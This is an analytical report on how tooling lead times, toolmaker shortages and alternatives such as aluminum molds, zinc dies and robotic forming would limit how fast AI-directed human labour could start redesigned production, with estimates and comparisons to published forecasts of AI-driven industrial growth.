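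These drafts need more work before a mold can be cut from them. Thin features can come out wrong, some surfaces have gaps, and cooling channels and gates are missing. The system also relies on patterns in the engineers' designs and doesn't check that the part can leave the mold. Qiu and colleagues call mold design a significant bottleneck, but they only compared the shapes on a computer. They didn't build a mold or time an engineer who used the drafts.

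AI has quickly become better at programming machine tools. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier tests in which GPT-4 could write machine code only for simple operations such as drilling. By November 2026, *MillBill* (2026) reported a system that writes programs for machining whole parts. A language model chooses the operations, cutters and cutting speeds. Ordinary software then calculates the cutter's path, simulates the cut and returns any errors to the model, which gets up to three attempts.

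On 100 parts, MillBill left an average of 97.4% of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design, compared with 94.3% for the best system in which a leading model wrote its own path-planning code. The ordinary software reached 97.0% without the language model, so the language model added little accuracy in this test. The test didn't measure cutting time or tool wear.

All the cuts were simulated, whereas in a real shop the cutter bends and wears and the steel warms up. A shop would also have to fix the last 2.6% before it could use the surface, and the test parts weren't large car-body dies. Faster programming finishes a die sooner if operators write programs at an idle machine, as some did in 2002, but not if a programmer prepares the next job while the machine cuts the current one. Reliable programs could save more time by letting a machine run overnight without an operator.

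There are fewer measured results for using AI to adjust a process that is already running. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) recommends that AI work through tested physics and planning tools, propose only limited changes to a cutting path, and leave approval to a person. That should prevent some expensive mistakes, but the machine may stand idle until the person responds.

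### Why a faster task may not mean a faster tool

Chip designers face a similar problem. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, separates the time to produce a design, the time to show that it is acceptable and the time to make the physical product. The software company Synopsys reported a speed-up of up to 50 times for one selected part of chip design, but Wang warns that this doesn't imply a similar cut in the time to deliver a chip.

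Wang also points out that AI can produce more candidate designs than engineers and test equipment can check. In a die shop, an AI might take an hour to suggest 20 ways to correct a twisted panel. The shop can cut only one into the die at a time, and each takes more than a week to try at the 2008 pace. More suggestions help only if the AI can also predict which one is likely to work.

For a whole tool, the useful measurement would compare the time from released part design to first acceptable part for similar tools made with and without AI. The AutoForm case comes closest because it reports the number of physical loops, but it gives no total lead time and doesn't test modern AI.

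### Are there enough toolmakers and machines?

The United States had 55,200 tool and die makers and 299,500 machinists in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*. The bureau expects the number of tool and die makers to fall 11%, to 49,300, by 2034 because automation will reduce the need for some of their work. Some machinists could become toolmakers, but the training takes years.

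Toolmakers can be in short supply even while their trade shrinks. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 4,700 job openings a year for toolmakers, which over ten years equals about 85% of the present workforce. Since the number of jobs is falling, these openings must come from people leaving. WardsAuto (2023) reported that shops were finding skilled employees scarcer and more expensive.

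Public counts of large milling machines and tryout presses are hard to find, but the Center for Automotive Research counted presses at the six shops in its benchmark. The American shops had between 1.0 and 4.2 tryout presses for each computer-controlled machine, and the Japanese shops had 0.5 and 1.0. If AI helped a shop with few presses machine more dies, the dies might wait at the press. Fewer loops would reduce that wait. Counting the first trial, a die that needs five loops visits the press six times, and a die that needs one loop visits it twice. Going from five loops to one could therefore let each press serve about three times as many dies.

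Better organization can also add capacity without new machines. The center describes one North American shop that raised its capacity by 50% between the early 1990s and 2002 with the same resources, and another that doubled its die output without adding labor hours.

Queues are an exception to the simple speed-up rule, because a small speed-up at a busy machine can remove a lot of waiting. In a basic queueing model, in which jobs arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait is:

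wait = average job time × share of time busy ÷ share of time idle

If a machine is busy 90% of the time and jobs take one day on average, a job waits an average of nine days before it starts. If AI shortens each job by 10%, the machine is busy 81% of the time and the wait falls to about 3.8 days. The shop may then accept more orders, which would make the wait longer again.

Real shops are often about this busy. In mid-2018, Canadian Plastics reported utilization of 88% for die shops and 77% for mold shops. But these figures are averages for whole shops, so a particular milling machine could have a much longer queue.

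### Did the predicted shortage of tooling happen?

Carmakers buy "vendor tooling" for use in their suppliers' factories. The consultancy Harbour Results (2013) predicted that by 2018 the North American car industry would need $15.2 billion of it a year, against a supply of $9.25 billion. MetalForming (2014) reported that the toolmakers' capacity was $11.25 billion, which narrows the gap from about $6 billion to $4 billion.

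The shortage didn't arrive as predicted. Plastics Technology's *2018's Tooling Turndown* reported that tooling spending was $10.3 billion in 2017, when toolmakers struggled to fill their orders and sent more work to other shops. Then carmakers dropped or delayed 14 launches. Late in 2018, spending was running about $2.2 billion below the year's forecast, toolmakers were using 79% of their capacity, and customers had put more than 15% of the work on hold.

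Harbour later predicted a slump instead, with spending falling below $7 billion in 2020–2021, according to Gardner Business Media's *North American Tooling Industry Faces Sharp Decline*. That proved right, although the pandemic made the comparison less meaningful. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Canadian Plastics' *Mold/die industry forecasts growth in 2022 despite challenges* and *North American tooling spend forecast to reach $8.3 billion in 2025*.

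| Year forecast | Harbour's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, forecast in 2013 | $15.2 billion needed | About $9.5 billion |
| 2018, initial forecast for the year | $11.7 billion | About $9.5 billion |
| 2020–2021 | Under $7 billion | $5.4 billion in 2021 |
| 2022 | $7 billion | $5.7 billion (estimate) |

The 2018 outcome is the $11.7 billion forecast minus the $2.2 billion shortfall, with two months of the year still to go. The series may not be fully comparable, since the slump forecast puts spending in the preceding years at about $13.5 billion, well above the $10.3 billion reported for 2017. Still, all three growth forecasts were too high, so Harbour's forecast of $8.3 billion for 2025 may also be too high. A final figure for that year is hard to find, but Kominek's *Manufacturers delay decisions amid soft demand, reshoring uncertainty* described weak markets for American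 plastics processors and mold builders in 2025.

When demand for tooling falls, the spare capacity doesn't last long. Mold and die shops reported utilization of 81 to 89% in 2021, when carmakers spent only about half as much on tooling as in 2017. Some shops may have found work in other industries, but others had probably closed or cut staff. A company that suddenly needs many tools after a slump may find fewer people able to make them.

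Canada could lose capacity in this way now. In April 2026 the United States began charging its metal tariffs on the full value of imported tools. A moldmaker told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the tariff on one mold rose from $1,500 to $36,000. Canadian moldmakers send about 80% of their output to the United States, and several witnesses expected shops to close or move. The witnesses had reason to stress the danger because they were asking for government help, but the tariff increase is large.

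China's shops, by contrast, are busy. Tools cost 50 to 60% less there, WardsAuto reported, and one large Chinese die maker had about 21 months of equipment orders in mid-2026. An AI could search the world for available machines much faster than a purchasing department, but it would still have to pay tariffs, wait for shipping and persuade a busy shop to take the job.

### Could AI instruction replace an experienced die fitter?

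A die fitter decides what to change on a die and then changes it, often by grinding and polishing. AI instruction looks more promising for the decision than for the handwork.

A poor decision adds another loop. In the cowl case that Hammett and colleagues described, a scan and calculated corrections got the die through tryout in one loop. An AI could do that kind of calculation and give a beginner precise instructions. It could also draw on records of thousands of earlier dies, if shops recorded what they changed and what happened. Few shops may have such records, since Tarraf and colleagues say a lack of data has slowed the use of machine learning in forming simulation.

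The Center for Automotive Research argued in 2002 that the craftsman who managed a whole die was already obsolete. It wanted toolmakers to concentrate on engineering and problem-solving, while other people specialized in setup, machining or tryout. A beginner can learn one of these narrower jobs sooner than the whole trade. Accurate machines also leave less metal to remove by hand.

But someone still has to do the handwork. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says toolmakers file, grind and adjust parts to fit, sometimes to within 0.0001 inch (0.0025 mm). A beginner can know where to grind and still tilt the grinder or remove too much. The shop may then have to weld on new metal, which takes longer than the original correction. Fitters also rely on cues that are hard to photograph, such as how a slide feels as it moves or how a press sounds when it closes unevenly.

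Suppose a loop takes nine working days, including three days of handwork by a fitter. If an AI-guided beginner needs six days for the same handwork, a loop takes 12 days. Five loops would then take 45 days with the fitter and 60 with the beginner, but the beginner would need only 36 days if the AI's better decisions reduced the number of loops to three. The beginner finishes sooner than the fitter only if the AI avoids at least two of the five loops, and one badly ground surface could use up the nine days saved by avoiding two.

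Public trials of beginners fitting production dies under AI instruction are hard to find. A fair trial would give experienced fitters and beginners similar dies and the same scans, then compare how many fitting loops and days each group needed and how many surfaces it spoiled. Until someone runs one, it is safer to assume that each large die still needs access to an experienced fitter. AI might let that fitter supervise several dies at once and finish the last few hundredths of a millimeter on each, while beginners handle cleaning, setup, measurement and coarse grinding.

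## When can production be redesigned without new hard tooling?

A company can often avoid new hard tooling if its product is small or has simple shapes, or if it needs only a few thousand units. It can start production within days or weeks by using existing parts, folding sheet metal instead of stamping it, or molding plastic in aluminum molds. Most of these methods cost more per unit and many are slow, so a company that wants high output soon may not have enough machines. Large curved body panels made in high volume still need hard dies.

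The long lead times in the earlier sections are partly a choice. A carmaker waits months for a die because the die then makes cheap panels for years. To get output quickly, an AI could compare thousands of designs and pick one that needs no tooling with a long lead time. For many products, then, tooling would not limit AI-directed labor.

### Using what already exists

The toaster company could buy a knob from a catalog instead of ordering a mold, then shape the lever to fit it. Stock parts usually arrive within days, and the seller publishes their dimensions. But a distributor may hold only 5,000 knobs, so an order for 500,000 has to wait for the knob maker to produce more from its own mold.

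The company could also keep the mold for an older model's base and design the new shell around it. That mold still has to make good samples, and it may need a new approval if it has moved to another factory. It also has to suit the job, unlike the ready-made equipment at the Mesquite artillery shell plant.

Some redesigns change only how the work is organized, not the parts. Suppose one worker needs ten minutes to assemble a toaster and a month to learn how. If 20 workers each do one half-minute step, a toaster still takes ten minutes of labor, but a beginner might learn a step in an hour. The AI can send out the new instructions the same day, but the workers can start right away only if the existing fixtures suit the new steps.

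A company without suitable fixtures can build modular ones. A modular fixture is a steel plate with a grid of accurate holes, plus standard pins, supports and clamps that bolt into it. With a kit in stock, a toolmaker can put together a simple fixture in a few hours and reuse the pieces after the job. This avoids the four to eight weeks that custom-made components typically take. But a modular fixture is bulkier than a custom one, and it may lack the features that stop a beginner from loading a part backward. A 3D printer can make a plastic block overnight to prevent this mistake. Printers can also make light-duty jigs, and mold inserts that last for tens or hundreds of shots.

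### Cutting, bending and machining

Replacing a toaster shell's rounded corners with straight folds removes the need for a custom die. A laser cuts the flat outline, and a press brake folds the sheet along one line at a time. Both machines follow programs and use standard tools, so the first shell can be ready within days.

For *How metalworking manufacturers decide whether to fabricate or stamp*, Bachman (2019) interviewed three American companies that offer both fabrication and stamping. One had made runs of 20,000 fairly large parts by laser and press brake because the customer needed them in six weeks, too soon to build a die. It worked on the die in the meantime and switched to stamping in week 12. The company said it did this regularly.

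Press brakes can fold a sheet but can't form it into a bowl. The same company had built dies for orders of only a few hundred parts because the parts' shapes couldn't be made without them.

Machining from solid metal allows many more shapes. A milling machine can cut the toaster's bracket from a block within days, typically to within about 0.1 mm. But machining is slow and wastes metal. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Rapid Freeform Sheet Metal Forming Technology* (2018) reports that aircraft makers often machine parts to avoid building dies, and may waste up to 95% of the metal, which in the worst case means cutting a 1 kg part from a 20 kg block.

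### Aluminum molds and zinc dies

For plastic parts, the usual shortcut is an aluminum mold. A February 2026 Industry Today article on rapid molding gives a lead time of three to four weeks, with first samples 10 to 14 days after the customer freezes the design, and a common run of 500 to 5,000 parts. The article promotes a toolmaker, so the times may be optimistic. The run lengths look low, since Protolabs says an aluminum mold can last tens of thousands of cycles.

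An aluminum mold can make parts about as fast as a steel one. At one toaster base every 30 seconds, 80 hours a week, it makes 9,600 a week, or 96,000 over the ten weeks a company might wait for a steel mold. One aluminum mold may wear out before then, so the company might need several to fill the gap. Manufacturers call molds used this way bridge tooling.

Carmakers use a similar shortcut for prototype panels, casting the dies from a zinc alloy that is easier to cast and machine than iron but wears faster. Cooper, Rossie and Gutowski (2017), in *An Environmental and Cost Analysis of Stamping Sheet Metal Parts*, asked managers at a Michigan die maker how long each step took. The steps added up to 246 hours, or about three weeks with two eight-hour shifts a day, including 60 hours for tryout. Die sets for hoods, roofs, doors and similar panels cost $39,000 to $53,500, and a set is likely to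 need replacing after 1,000 parts. These figures cover only the main forming dies, not the trimming and flanging that the panel still needs.

A one-sided zinc die is simpler still. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Rapid Freeform Sheet Metal Forming* (2016) reports that parts are available in one to eight weeks, but with only 10 to 50 parts per die.

### Forming sheet metal without dies

Incremental forming uses no die. A frame grips the edges of the sheet while a rounded tool presses it into shape a little at a time, following a programmed path. Some systems use two tools, one on each side. In a project that ended in 2017, Ford and its partners made an aluminum outer hood this way within a week of receiving the design, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

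Freeform sheet metal forming is slow. The project's final report, *Rapid Freeform Sheet Metal Forming* (Kiridena, Verma and colleagues, 2018), gives an average of 135 minutes for a steel cone 300 mm across and 80 mm deep. A press with zinc dies took 2.8 minutes to make a truck hood.

Machina Labs, a California company, now does this with pairs of robot arms. Its chief executive said in *Machina Labs uses robotics, AI to customize automotive body manufacturing* (Demaitre, 2025) that a customer can get a first part hours after finishing the design, compared with three months to a year using dies. That comparison leaves out zinc dies, and the first part may not be acceptable. Bordeenithikasem and Raeisinia (2025), who work for the company, explain in *Advanced Manufacturing* that the first part is typically close to the right shape but outside the tolerance. The system scans it, changes the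 tool path and forms another part, repeating this until one passes. Springback therefore requires repeated corrections, as it does with dies, but each correction changes a program instead of a die.

*The NRC's precise and rapid dieless forming method of aluminum sheet metal*, an undated National Research Council of Canada article about a project for a snowmobile maker, gives a more cautious figure. Going from design to part took a week or two with dieless forming, compared with up to six months with dies. The council planned its system around industrial robots that the snowmobile maker already owned.

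Accuracy is the main weakness. The Ford and Canadian projects both aimed for 1 mm, but critical surfaces on a car panel often have a tolerance of 0.5 mm. *Influence of Tool-Axis Orientation on Dimensional Accuracy* (Bârsan, Maroșan and colleagues, 2026) still calls accuracy a major challenge. *Influence of different lubrication strategies on surface quality and geometric accuracy* (Vedanthu, Ayvar Soberanis and colleagues, 2026) says that gaps in knowledge about accuracy and surface quality limit industrial use.

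The formed panels may also need a fixture later. When Machina Labs made a tank for NASA, workers welded the panels together by hand in a weld fixture.

Beginners need training before they can run such a system. *How Machina Labs Is Reshaping Defense Manufacturing with AI-Driven 7-Axis Robotics* (Aerospace & Defense Technology, May 2026) reports that new employees train for one to two months. Machina Labs' next factory will have 50 robot cells and about 150 workers.

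### The options compared

The times and tool lives for aluminum molds, zinc dies and robotic forming come from the sources above. Most of the other figures are rough engineering estimates for small parts.

| Method | Time to first part | Output or tool life | Tolerance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock part | Days | Limited by the seller's stock | Published by the seller | No tooling |
| Existing mold | Days to weeks | Same as before | Same as before | Samples and approval |
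| New order of work | Hours to days | Often lower at first | Same as before | Training |
| Laser and press brake | Days | Minutes per part | 0.2–0.5 mm | Low setup, high unit cost |
| Machining from solid | Days | Minutes to hours per part | About 0.1 mm | Low setup, very high unit cost |
| Modular fixture | Hours to days | Reusable | About 0.1 mm | Hundreds to thousands of dollars |
| 3D-printed jig or mold insert | One to several days | Light use, or tens to hundreds of shots | 0.2–0.5 mm | Tens to hundreds of dollars |
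| Aluminum mold | 2–4 weeks | Thousands to tens of thousands of shots | About 0.1 mm | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars |
| Zinc die set for a car panel | About 3 weeks | About 1,000 parts | 0.5–1 mm | $39,000–53,500 |
| Robotic forming | Hours to 2 weeks | Minutes to hours per part | Goal of 1 mm | No die, high unit cost |

### A break-even calculation

Hard tooling has a high fixed cost (F) and a low cost per unit (c). For soft tooling, or for a method with no special tools, it is usually the other way round. Hard tooling becomes cheaper above this number of units:

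break-even = (F hard − F soft) ÷ (c soft − c hard)

Suppose a stamping die for the toaster's shell costs $60,000, and each stamped shell then costs $0.50 plus metal. Programming the laser and press brake costs $2,000, and each folded shell costs $5.50 plus the same metal:

(60,000 − 2,000) ÷ (5.50 − 0.50) = 11,600 shells

The prices are invented, but the result is realistic. Two of the companies in Bachman's article consider stamping when volume reaches about 5,000 or 6,000 parts a year, and The Fabricator's *Making the transition from fabricating to stamping* gives 5,000 to 10,000 as a rule of thumb. At 6,000 shells a year, the toaster company would break even in just under two years. If the part needed a $300,000 die, the price one of those companies mentioned for a complicated tool, the break-even point would rise to 59,600 shells.

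The same reasoning applies to castings. In a teaching example from the University of Cambridge, sand casting is cheaper than die casting until the run reaches 9,000 small parts.

The break-even point, below which robotic forming is cheaper than a stamping die, depends heavily on forming speed. RoboDK's *How to Save 90% Per Part With Robotic Incremental Forming*, a blog post from a robot-software vendor, assumes $33 an hour, 7.5 parts an hour and a $41 fixture, which works out to $4.40 per part before metal. Compared with the toaster's stamping die, the break-even point would be about 15,000 parts. If each part took 135 minutes, like Ford's cone, it would cost about $74, and the break-even point would drop to about 800 parts. Kiridena and colleagues also estimate a break-even point in the hundreds, and *Incremental sheet metal forming*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IWU, recommends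 the method for 1 to 1,000 parts.

### When the buyer is in a hurry

The break-even formula leaves out the value of time. Suppose the toaster company can start making folded shells in one week but must wait 12 weeks for the die. It wants to sell 2,000 toasters a week and would earn $15 on each one with a stamped shell. In the 11 weeks before the die arrives, it could make 22,000 folded shells. They would cost an extra $110,000, plus $2,000 for programming, but the toasters would earn $330,000 before those extra costs. The company should fold shells until the die arrives and then switch to stamping, unless its customers would have waited for the toasters anyway.

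A government that needs ventilators may care even less about unit cost, in which case the number of available machines limits output. If a shell takes three minutes to fold on a press brake, one brake running 80 hours a week can fold 1,600. Making 20,000 a week would take 13 brakes and, with two shifts, 26 operators. A press with the right die, at 30 strokes a minute, could make all 20,000 in about 11 hours.

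An AI could look for idle press brakes in dozens of shops and send them all the same program. Someone would still have to check that shells from different machines fit the same base. Spare capacity may also be small, since one company told Bachman that making 15,000 of one part a year would use up all the company's time on a laser or punching machine.

### Which products can avoid hard tooling?

Redesigning to avoid new hard tooling works best for products made mostly of flat, folded, machined or purchased parts, such as electrical cabinets, workbenches, carts and simple machine frames. It also suits spare parts and aircraft panels needed in small numbers. The toaster can also avoid hard tooling at first by using a catalog knob, a folded shell and a base made in an aluminum mold.

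Sometimes a single part determines whether a product needs new hard tooling. A washing machine's cabinet can be folded from sheet metal, but a one-piece plastic tub needs a large mold. The planner could use a welded steel tub instead, if enough welders were available and the extra weight was acceptable.

Zinc dies are not a practical substitute for hard tooling when stamping outer body panels for a popular car. *Economic Analysis of Hydro-Mechanical Sheet Metal Forming* (1999) says conventional stamping becomes fully economical at about 200,000 parts a year, with iron dies that can cost well over $1 million but last for more than five million strokes. Making 200,000 hoods a year with zinc dies would wear out about 200 sets. At $53,500 each, they would cost $10.7 million a year, and the die shop would need to have about a dozen sets in progress at any time.

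Robotic forming would do no better. At 135 minutes per hood, making 200,000 hoods a year would take 75 machines, each running 6,000 hours. That is more than two years' output at the 30 to 35 cells a year that Machina Labs is working toward. The 135-minute figure is also optimistic, because a truck hood has about 30 times the area of Ford's test cone. A car also needs several other outer panels.

A planner could avoid these dies by designing a car with flat, folded panels. But that would be a different car, which would have to pass its own crash tests, and its other parts would still need tools.

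## How fast could an AI directing human labor start redesigned production?

An AI could change how people work within days if the existing tools suit the new tasks. If new tools are needed, a small molded product would take about one to five months from a released design to the first saleable units, a car body about nine months to two years, and a large aircraft structure six months to three years. Published forecasts of AI-driven industrial growth mostly estimate the size of the gain or the growth rate once production is running, and largely leave out the time needed to get new tools.

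### Three forecasts

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) comes closest to addressing this question, because people do the physical work in the first stage it describes. Workers would carry phones or other sensors, and an AI would advise each person in real time while also improving whole factories. The paper estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold. This figure is rounded down from 12, the product of factors of about 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organizations and 2 for more manual workers once AI has taken over desk jobs.

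The factor for workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which the very best people produced 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. The factor for organizations comes from studies in which top firms were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average ones. Combined with a doubling of the number of manual workers, the low ends of both ranges give a gain of about 5, and the high ends give 14. Some of this gain may be double counted, since good firms tend to have good workers. The number of manual workers can double only where at least half of the workforce now does something else.

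Davidson and Hadshar think AI direction could spread quite quickly in principle, depending on how well people adapt, on regulation and on "other human factors". They don't list tools among these factors, but they assume a smaller improvement for firms than they otherwise might, because AI without advanced robots would be slow to improve a firm's physical equipment.

Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI studied production growth before and after sudden rises in demand. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything. The last column below is the second growth figure divided by the first.

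| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, World War II | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, World War II | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, World War II | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, World War II | About 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

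In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the ratio was between 1.4 and 2.2. For fighter planes, that meant output doubled every eight months instead of every three years. Denain and Rivière don't mention dies or molds, though their factory times include installing and qualifying equipment. Most of the industries in the table were also already making the product when demand rose, so their growth rates are weak evidence of how long it takes to start making a new one. The synthetic rubber industry did start from almost nothing, and it took four years to build.

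*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that no other technology improves. Binder uses government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to calculate that such an economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. The first doubling from today's economy would take several years, because the United States makes too little of the machinery that makes other machinery.

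Binder's model includes delays for equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* uses an average of one month for equipment and six months for structures, but notes that specialized equipment can take over a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* gives each industry its own delay, which covers production time but not the time an order waits in a queue. Leaving out the queue is reasonable for an economy that has had years to build more tool shops, but a company that orders a die in the first year has to wait in the queue at existing tool shops.

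### Estimating the start-up time

The time from a released product design to the first saleable products is roughly:

start-up time = design and build of the slowest tool + (correction loops × length of a loop) + approval + line work and training that can't overlap with the rest

Only the slowest tool counts because different shops can make the others at the same time. The formula leaves out product design, crash tests and aircraft certification. Most of the values below come from the lead times in earlier sections, and all are in weeks.

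| Case | Slowest tool | Correction | Approval | Line work and training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions only | 0 | 0 | 0–5 | 0.2–1 | 0.2–6 |
| Small molded and assembled product | 2–12 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 0–2 | 4–22 |
| Car body | 17–46 | 9–28 | 3–5 | 10–26 | 39–105 |
| Aircraft structure | 17–104 | 4–18 | 1–3 | 4–26 | 26–151 |

For new instructions, the low value is a day of practice. The high value applies if a customer demands a full approval file because the process has changed, and people then need a week of training.

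In the fast case for a small product, the toaster company uses an aluminum mold, which can make its first samples about two weeks after the design is final. One correction takes a week and the company's own tests take another, while the workers train, so the total is about four weeks. The company can meet this schedule only if it builds its fixtures from a modular kit, because custom-made parts would take too long. With a steel mold that takes six weeks, the total would be about eight weeks.

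The slow case includes a 12-week steel mold, two correction loops, a five-week approval and two more weeks to get the line running. This may count some correction time twice, because some toolmakers include corrections in their 12 weeks. But the total could also be too short for a product with several molds, since any of them could be late. Even Maximum Mold Group, which won an award for its lead times, delivers only 95 to 98% of its tools on time, according to MoldMaking Technology's *And the MMT 2018 Leadtime Leader Winner Is*.

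The low value for the car body starts with the 17 weeks that the Japanese shops in the Center for Automotive Research's benchmark took to design and build a set of dies, before tryout. This assumes enough shops to make the dies for every panel at once. Five correction loops add nine weeks. The carmaker then has ten weeks to tune its welding fixtures with the final panels, about as long as the hurried European carmaker of 2001 had. The high value uses the mold seller's times for a full set of body dies and allows six months for tuning. Builders can put up the welding line while the shops make the dies.

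McKinsey puts the time from the end of design validation to the start of production at about 14 to 30 months, depending on the type of carmaker. The estimate of 9 to 24 months covers most of that range. Its low end is shorter than the time for any group McKinsey compared, because it combines the fastest steps from several projects.

The aircraft values have the weakest support. The slowest tool could be a simple hand-adjusted panel jig that takes four months or a wing jig that takes two years. Public sources don't give the number of correction loops for such jigs, so the table uses an assumed range from one four-week loop to three six-week loops. The training times are also assumptions, and six months may be too short for beginners because aircraft assembly has depended so much on skilled people.

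If an AI designed the car's dies instantly and got them right after one correction loop instead of five, the fast case would still take about 27 weeks, down from 39. This assumes that the AI's first correction works on every panel.

### Delay and growth

A long wait for tools matters less to someone planning over a longer period. Suppose new instructions would double a factory's output at once, while a redesigned product would raise it tenfold after nine months. After a year, a factory using the new instructions would have made 24 months' worth of output at the old rate. A factory that waited for the redesign would have made nine months' worth before the change and 30 months' worth in the three months after it, for a total of 39. It would overtake the first factory soon after month ten. If the new tools took two years, it would overtake after 27 months.

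A sensible company would do both, and a real factory would take months to reach the higher rate. Still, the example shows why people can disagree about whether tooling matters. A nine-month delay hardly changes the outcome over five years, but in a six-month emergency the redesigned product would arrive too late to help.

The gains from Davidson and Hadshar's three factors would also come at different times. Better instructions could make workers more productive within days or weeks. Additional workers could run a second or third shift with the same tools, unless the plant already runs around the clock. Better organization would depend partly on new layouts, equipment and simpler product designs, so some of its gains would have to wait for tools. By their estimates, output could rise up to fourfold before any new tool was ready. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because beginners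 need time to learn and suppliers would have to deliver four times as much material.

Once the first set of tools works, increasing production further depends on making more sets. A second mold should need fewer corrections than the first, since the toolmaker already knows the right shape, but cutting it still takes machine time.

Part 3 of the Binder series gives a simple formula for how such delays slow an economy that reinvests everything it makes:

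g = a × e^(−g × delay)

Here g is the yearly growth rate, a is what the growth rate would be without any delay, and the delay is in years. If a is 0.8, output doubles about every ten months without a delay and every 16 months with a delay of nine months. If better technology doubled a to 1.6, the doubling time would fall from ten months to five without the delay, and from 16 months to ten with it. Delays therefore reduce growth more in an economy that could otherwise expand very fast. The formula applies the same delay to all equipment, though, and most equipment takes much less time to make than a set of car dies.

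### How many redesigns a year?

If an AI has to learn from the factory's experience with one redesign before making the next, the start-up time limits how often it can redesign the product. It could revise written instructions every day, or about nine times a year if every revision needs a five-week approval and a week of training. It could redesign a small product two to 13 times a year, a car body once every nine months to two years, and a wing that needs a new jig perhaps once every three years.

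A company can launch products more often by overlapping their development, as phone makers do, but its engineers then release the second design before they have seen the first in production. An AI could run thousands of simulations while it waits for tools, which would help with faults that simulation can predict. But if beginners keep installing a part wrongly because of a detail nobody thought to simulate, the AI would learn this only after the line starts. It could change the instructions that day, but correcting the part's shape might require another tool.

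Frequent changes can also make each redesign slower. The Center for Automotive Research warned that the streamlined Japanese method of building dies coped poorly with large numbers of engineering changes during construction. An AI that kept sending improvements to the die shop could lose the short lead time it expected. If reworking a die takes a little under two weeks, ten separate changes would add about four months. Two batches of five changes might add only one month, so the AI would often do better to hold a good idea until the next batch.

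### Could an AI avoid the wait?

An AI could shorten the wait by ordering tools before anyone needs them. This works well for standard equipment, such as modular fixture kits, mold bases and press brakes, because the buyer doesn't have to know the product yet. For a product-specific die, the AI has to predict the design. If it has narrowed the toaster's shell to five designs, it could order all five dies at $60,000 each and discard four, wasting $240,000. That would be worthwhile if the company would otherwise lose 12 weeks of sales at $30,000 a week, or $360,000. It would rarely be worthwhile for a whole car body, which needs dozens of dies that can each cost far more.

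Ordering tooling ahead starts the work earlier but doesn't shorten it, so it helps with needs that the AI can foresee. An order for hundreds of large dies would also be hard to hide from the toolmakers, foundries and steel suppliers filling it.

Tool shop capacity would limit how many new products an AI could start at once. An AI can design a thousand products at the same time, and they would take no longer than one if there were enough tool shops, but they would all need the same machines. In Wayne State University's *Global Tooling Supplier Selection*, a teaching case about a carmaker, a manager worries that a die shop can't give the company priority while other customers' tools tie up its large milling machines and tryout presses. Spreading the work across the world also adds costs. The same manager remembers large stampings that had to be flown from China to the United States, which used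 up most of the savings.

Die shops reported using 88% of their capacity in mid-2018, so they could have handled about 14% more work. By a rough calculation, if orders rose by 50% and stayed there for a year, the shops would fall behind by 36% of a normal year's orders, and a new customer would wait almost four months longer. An AI with enough money could pay to have its tools made first, but this would delay other customers' tools. Tool shops would eventually expand, which is why Binder can leave queues out of a long-run model.

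Some aims require no new tools. A government that wants more of a truck already in production can add shifts, and the AI can help by training people and finding materials. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* estimates that running all existing equipment around the clock would let a fully automated economy double its electricity output in 2.4 years instead of 4.3, not counting construction delays. A new industry can also start without purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière report that production of small drones for the war in Ukraine began in artisan workshops and grew to over two million a year.

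Converting a plant to a different product is harder. Davidson and Hadshar expect producers to reassign existing equipment before they build new factories, which should get the first robots built sooner. According to Part 2, tearing down and reusing existing capital would save the economy as a whole a few months at most, because most of that capital either makes things people still need or, like housing, is of no use for building factories. An individual car plant could still be very useful for making trucks.

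Approval is the easiest step to skip, but skipping it wouldn't save much time on most large products. For the car body, it takes three to five of the 39 to 105 weeks, or 5 to 8%. For the small product, it takes about a quarter of the total. A company can safely drop some of the paperwork, and a government in a hurry can accept more risk. If the company also drops the physical tests, it may not discover that parts don't fit until customers have them. The Mesquite shell plant shows how expensive it can be to order a whole line before proving the process. Airliners are an exception because approval of the aircraft itself can take years, so a government that waived it could save far more than the one to three weeks in the table.

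The best argument against using these lead times as a limit is that they describe past practice rather than physical minimums. Baker thought a shop could design and build a mold in two weeks if it eliminated the waiting, at a time when the average was probably about 20 weeks. Large dies could also be made faster. If the machining for a set of car dies takes 440 hours, one machine running nonstop could finish it in about 18 days, and several machines could finish sooner. Iron still has to cool and someone has to test the dies, but the physical minimum is probably far below current lead times.

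New methods could shorten lead times further. *Toward deep automation* argues that the crucial step is to automate the design and construction of the machines that make products, and says that making those machines' specialized components may be a bottleneck today. If AI removed that bottleneck, lead times from 2002 or 2026 would be a poor guide to later production. But companies would first have to build the new toolmaking machines with their existing shops, machines and workers, and then fix the new machines until they worked.

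A commenter in the online discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs* guesses that the world would be making a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. As evidence that bottlenecks can be overcome, the commenter points out that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. If an AI made every step in the car body estimate five times as fast, the total would still be 8 to 21 weeks.

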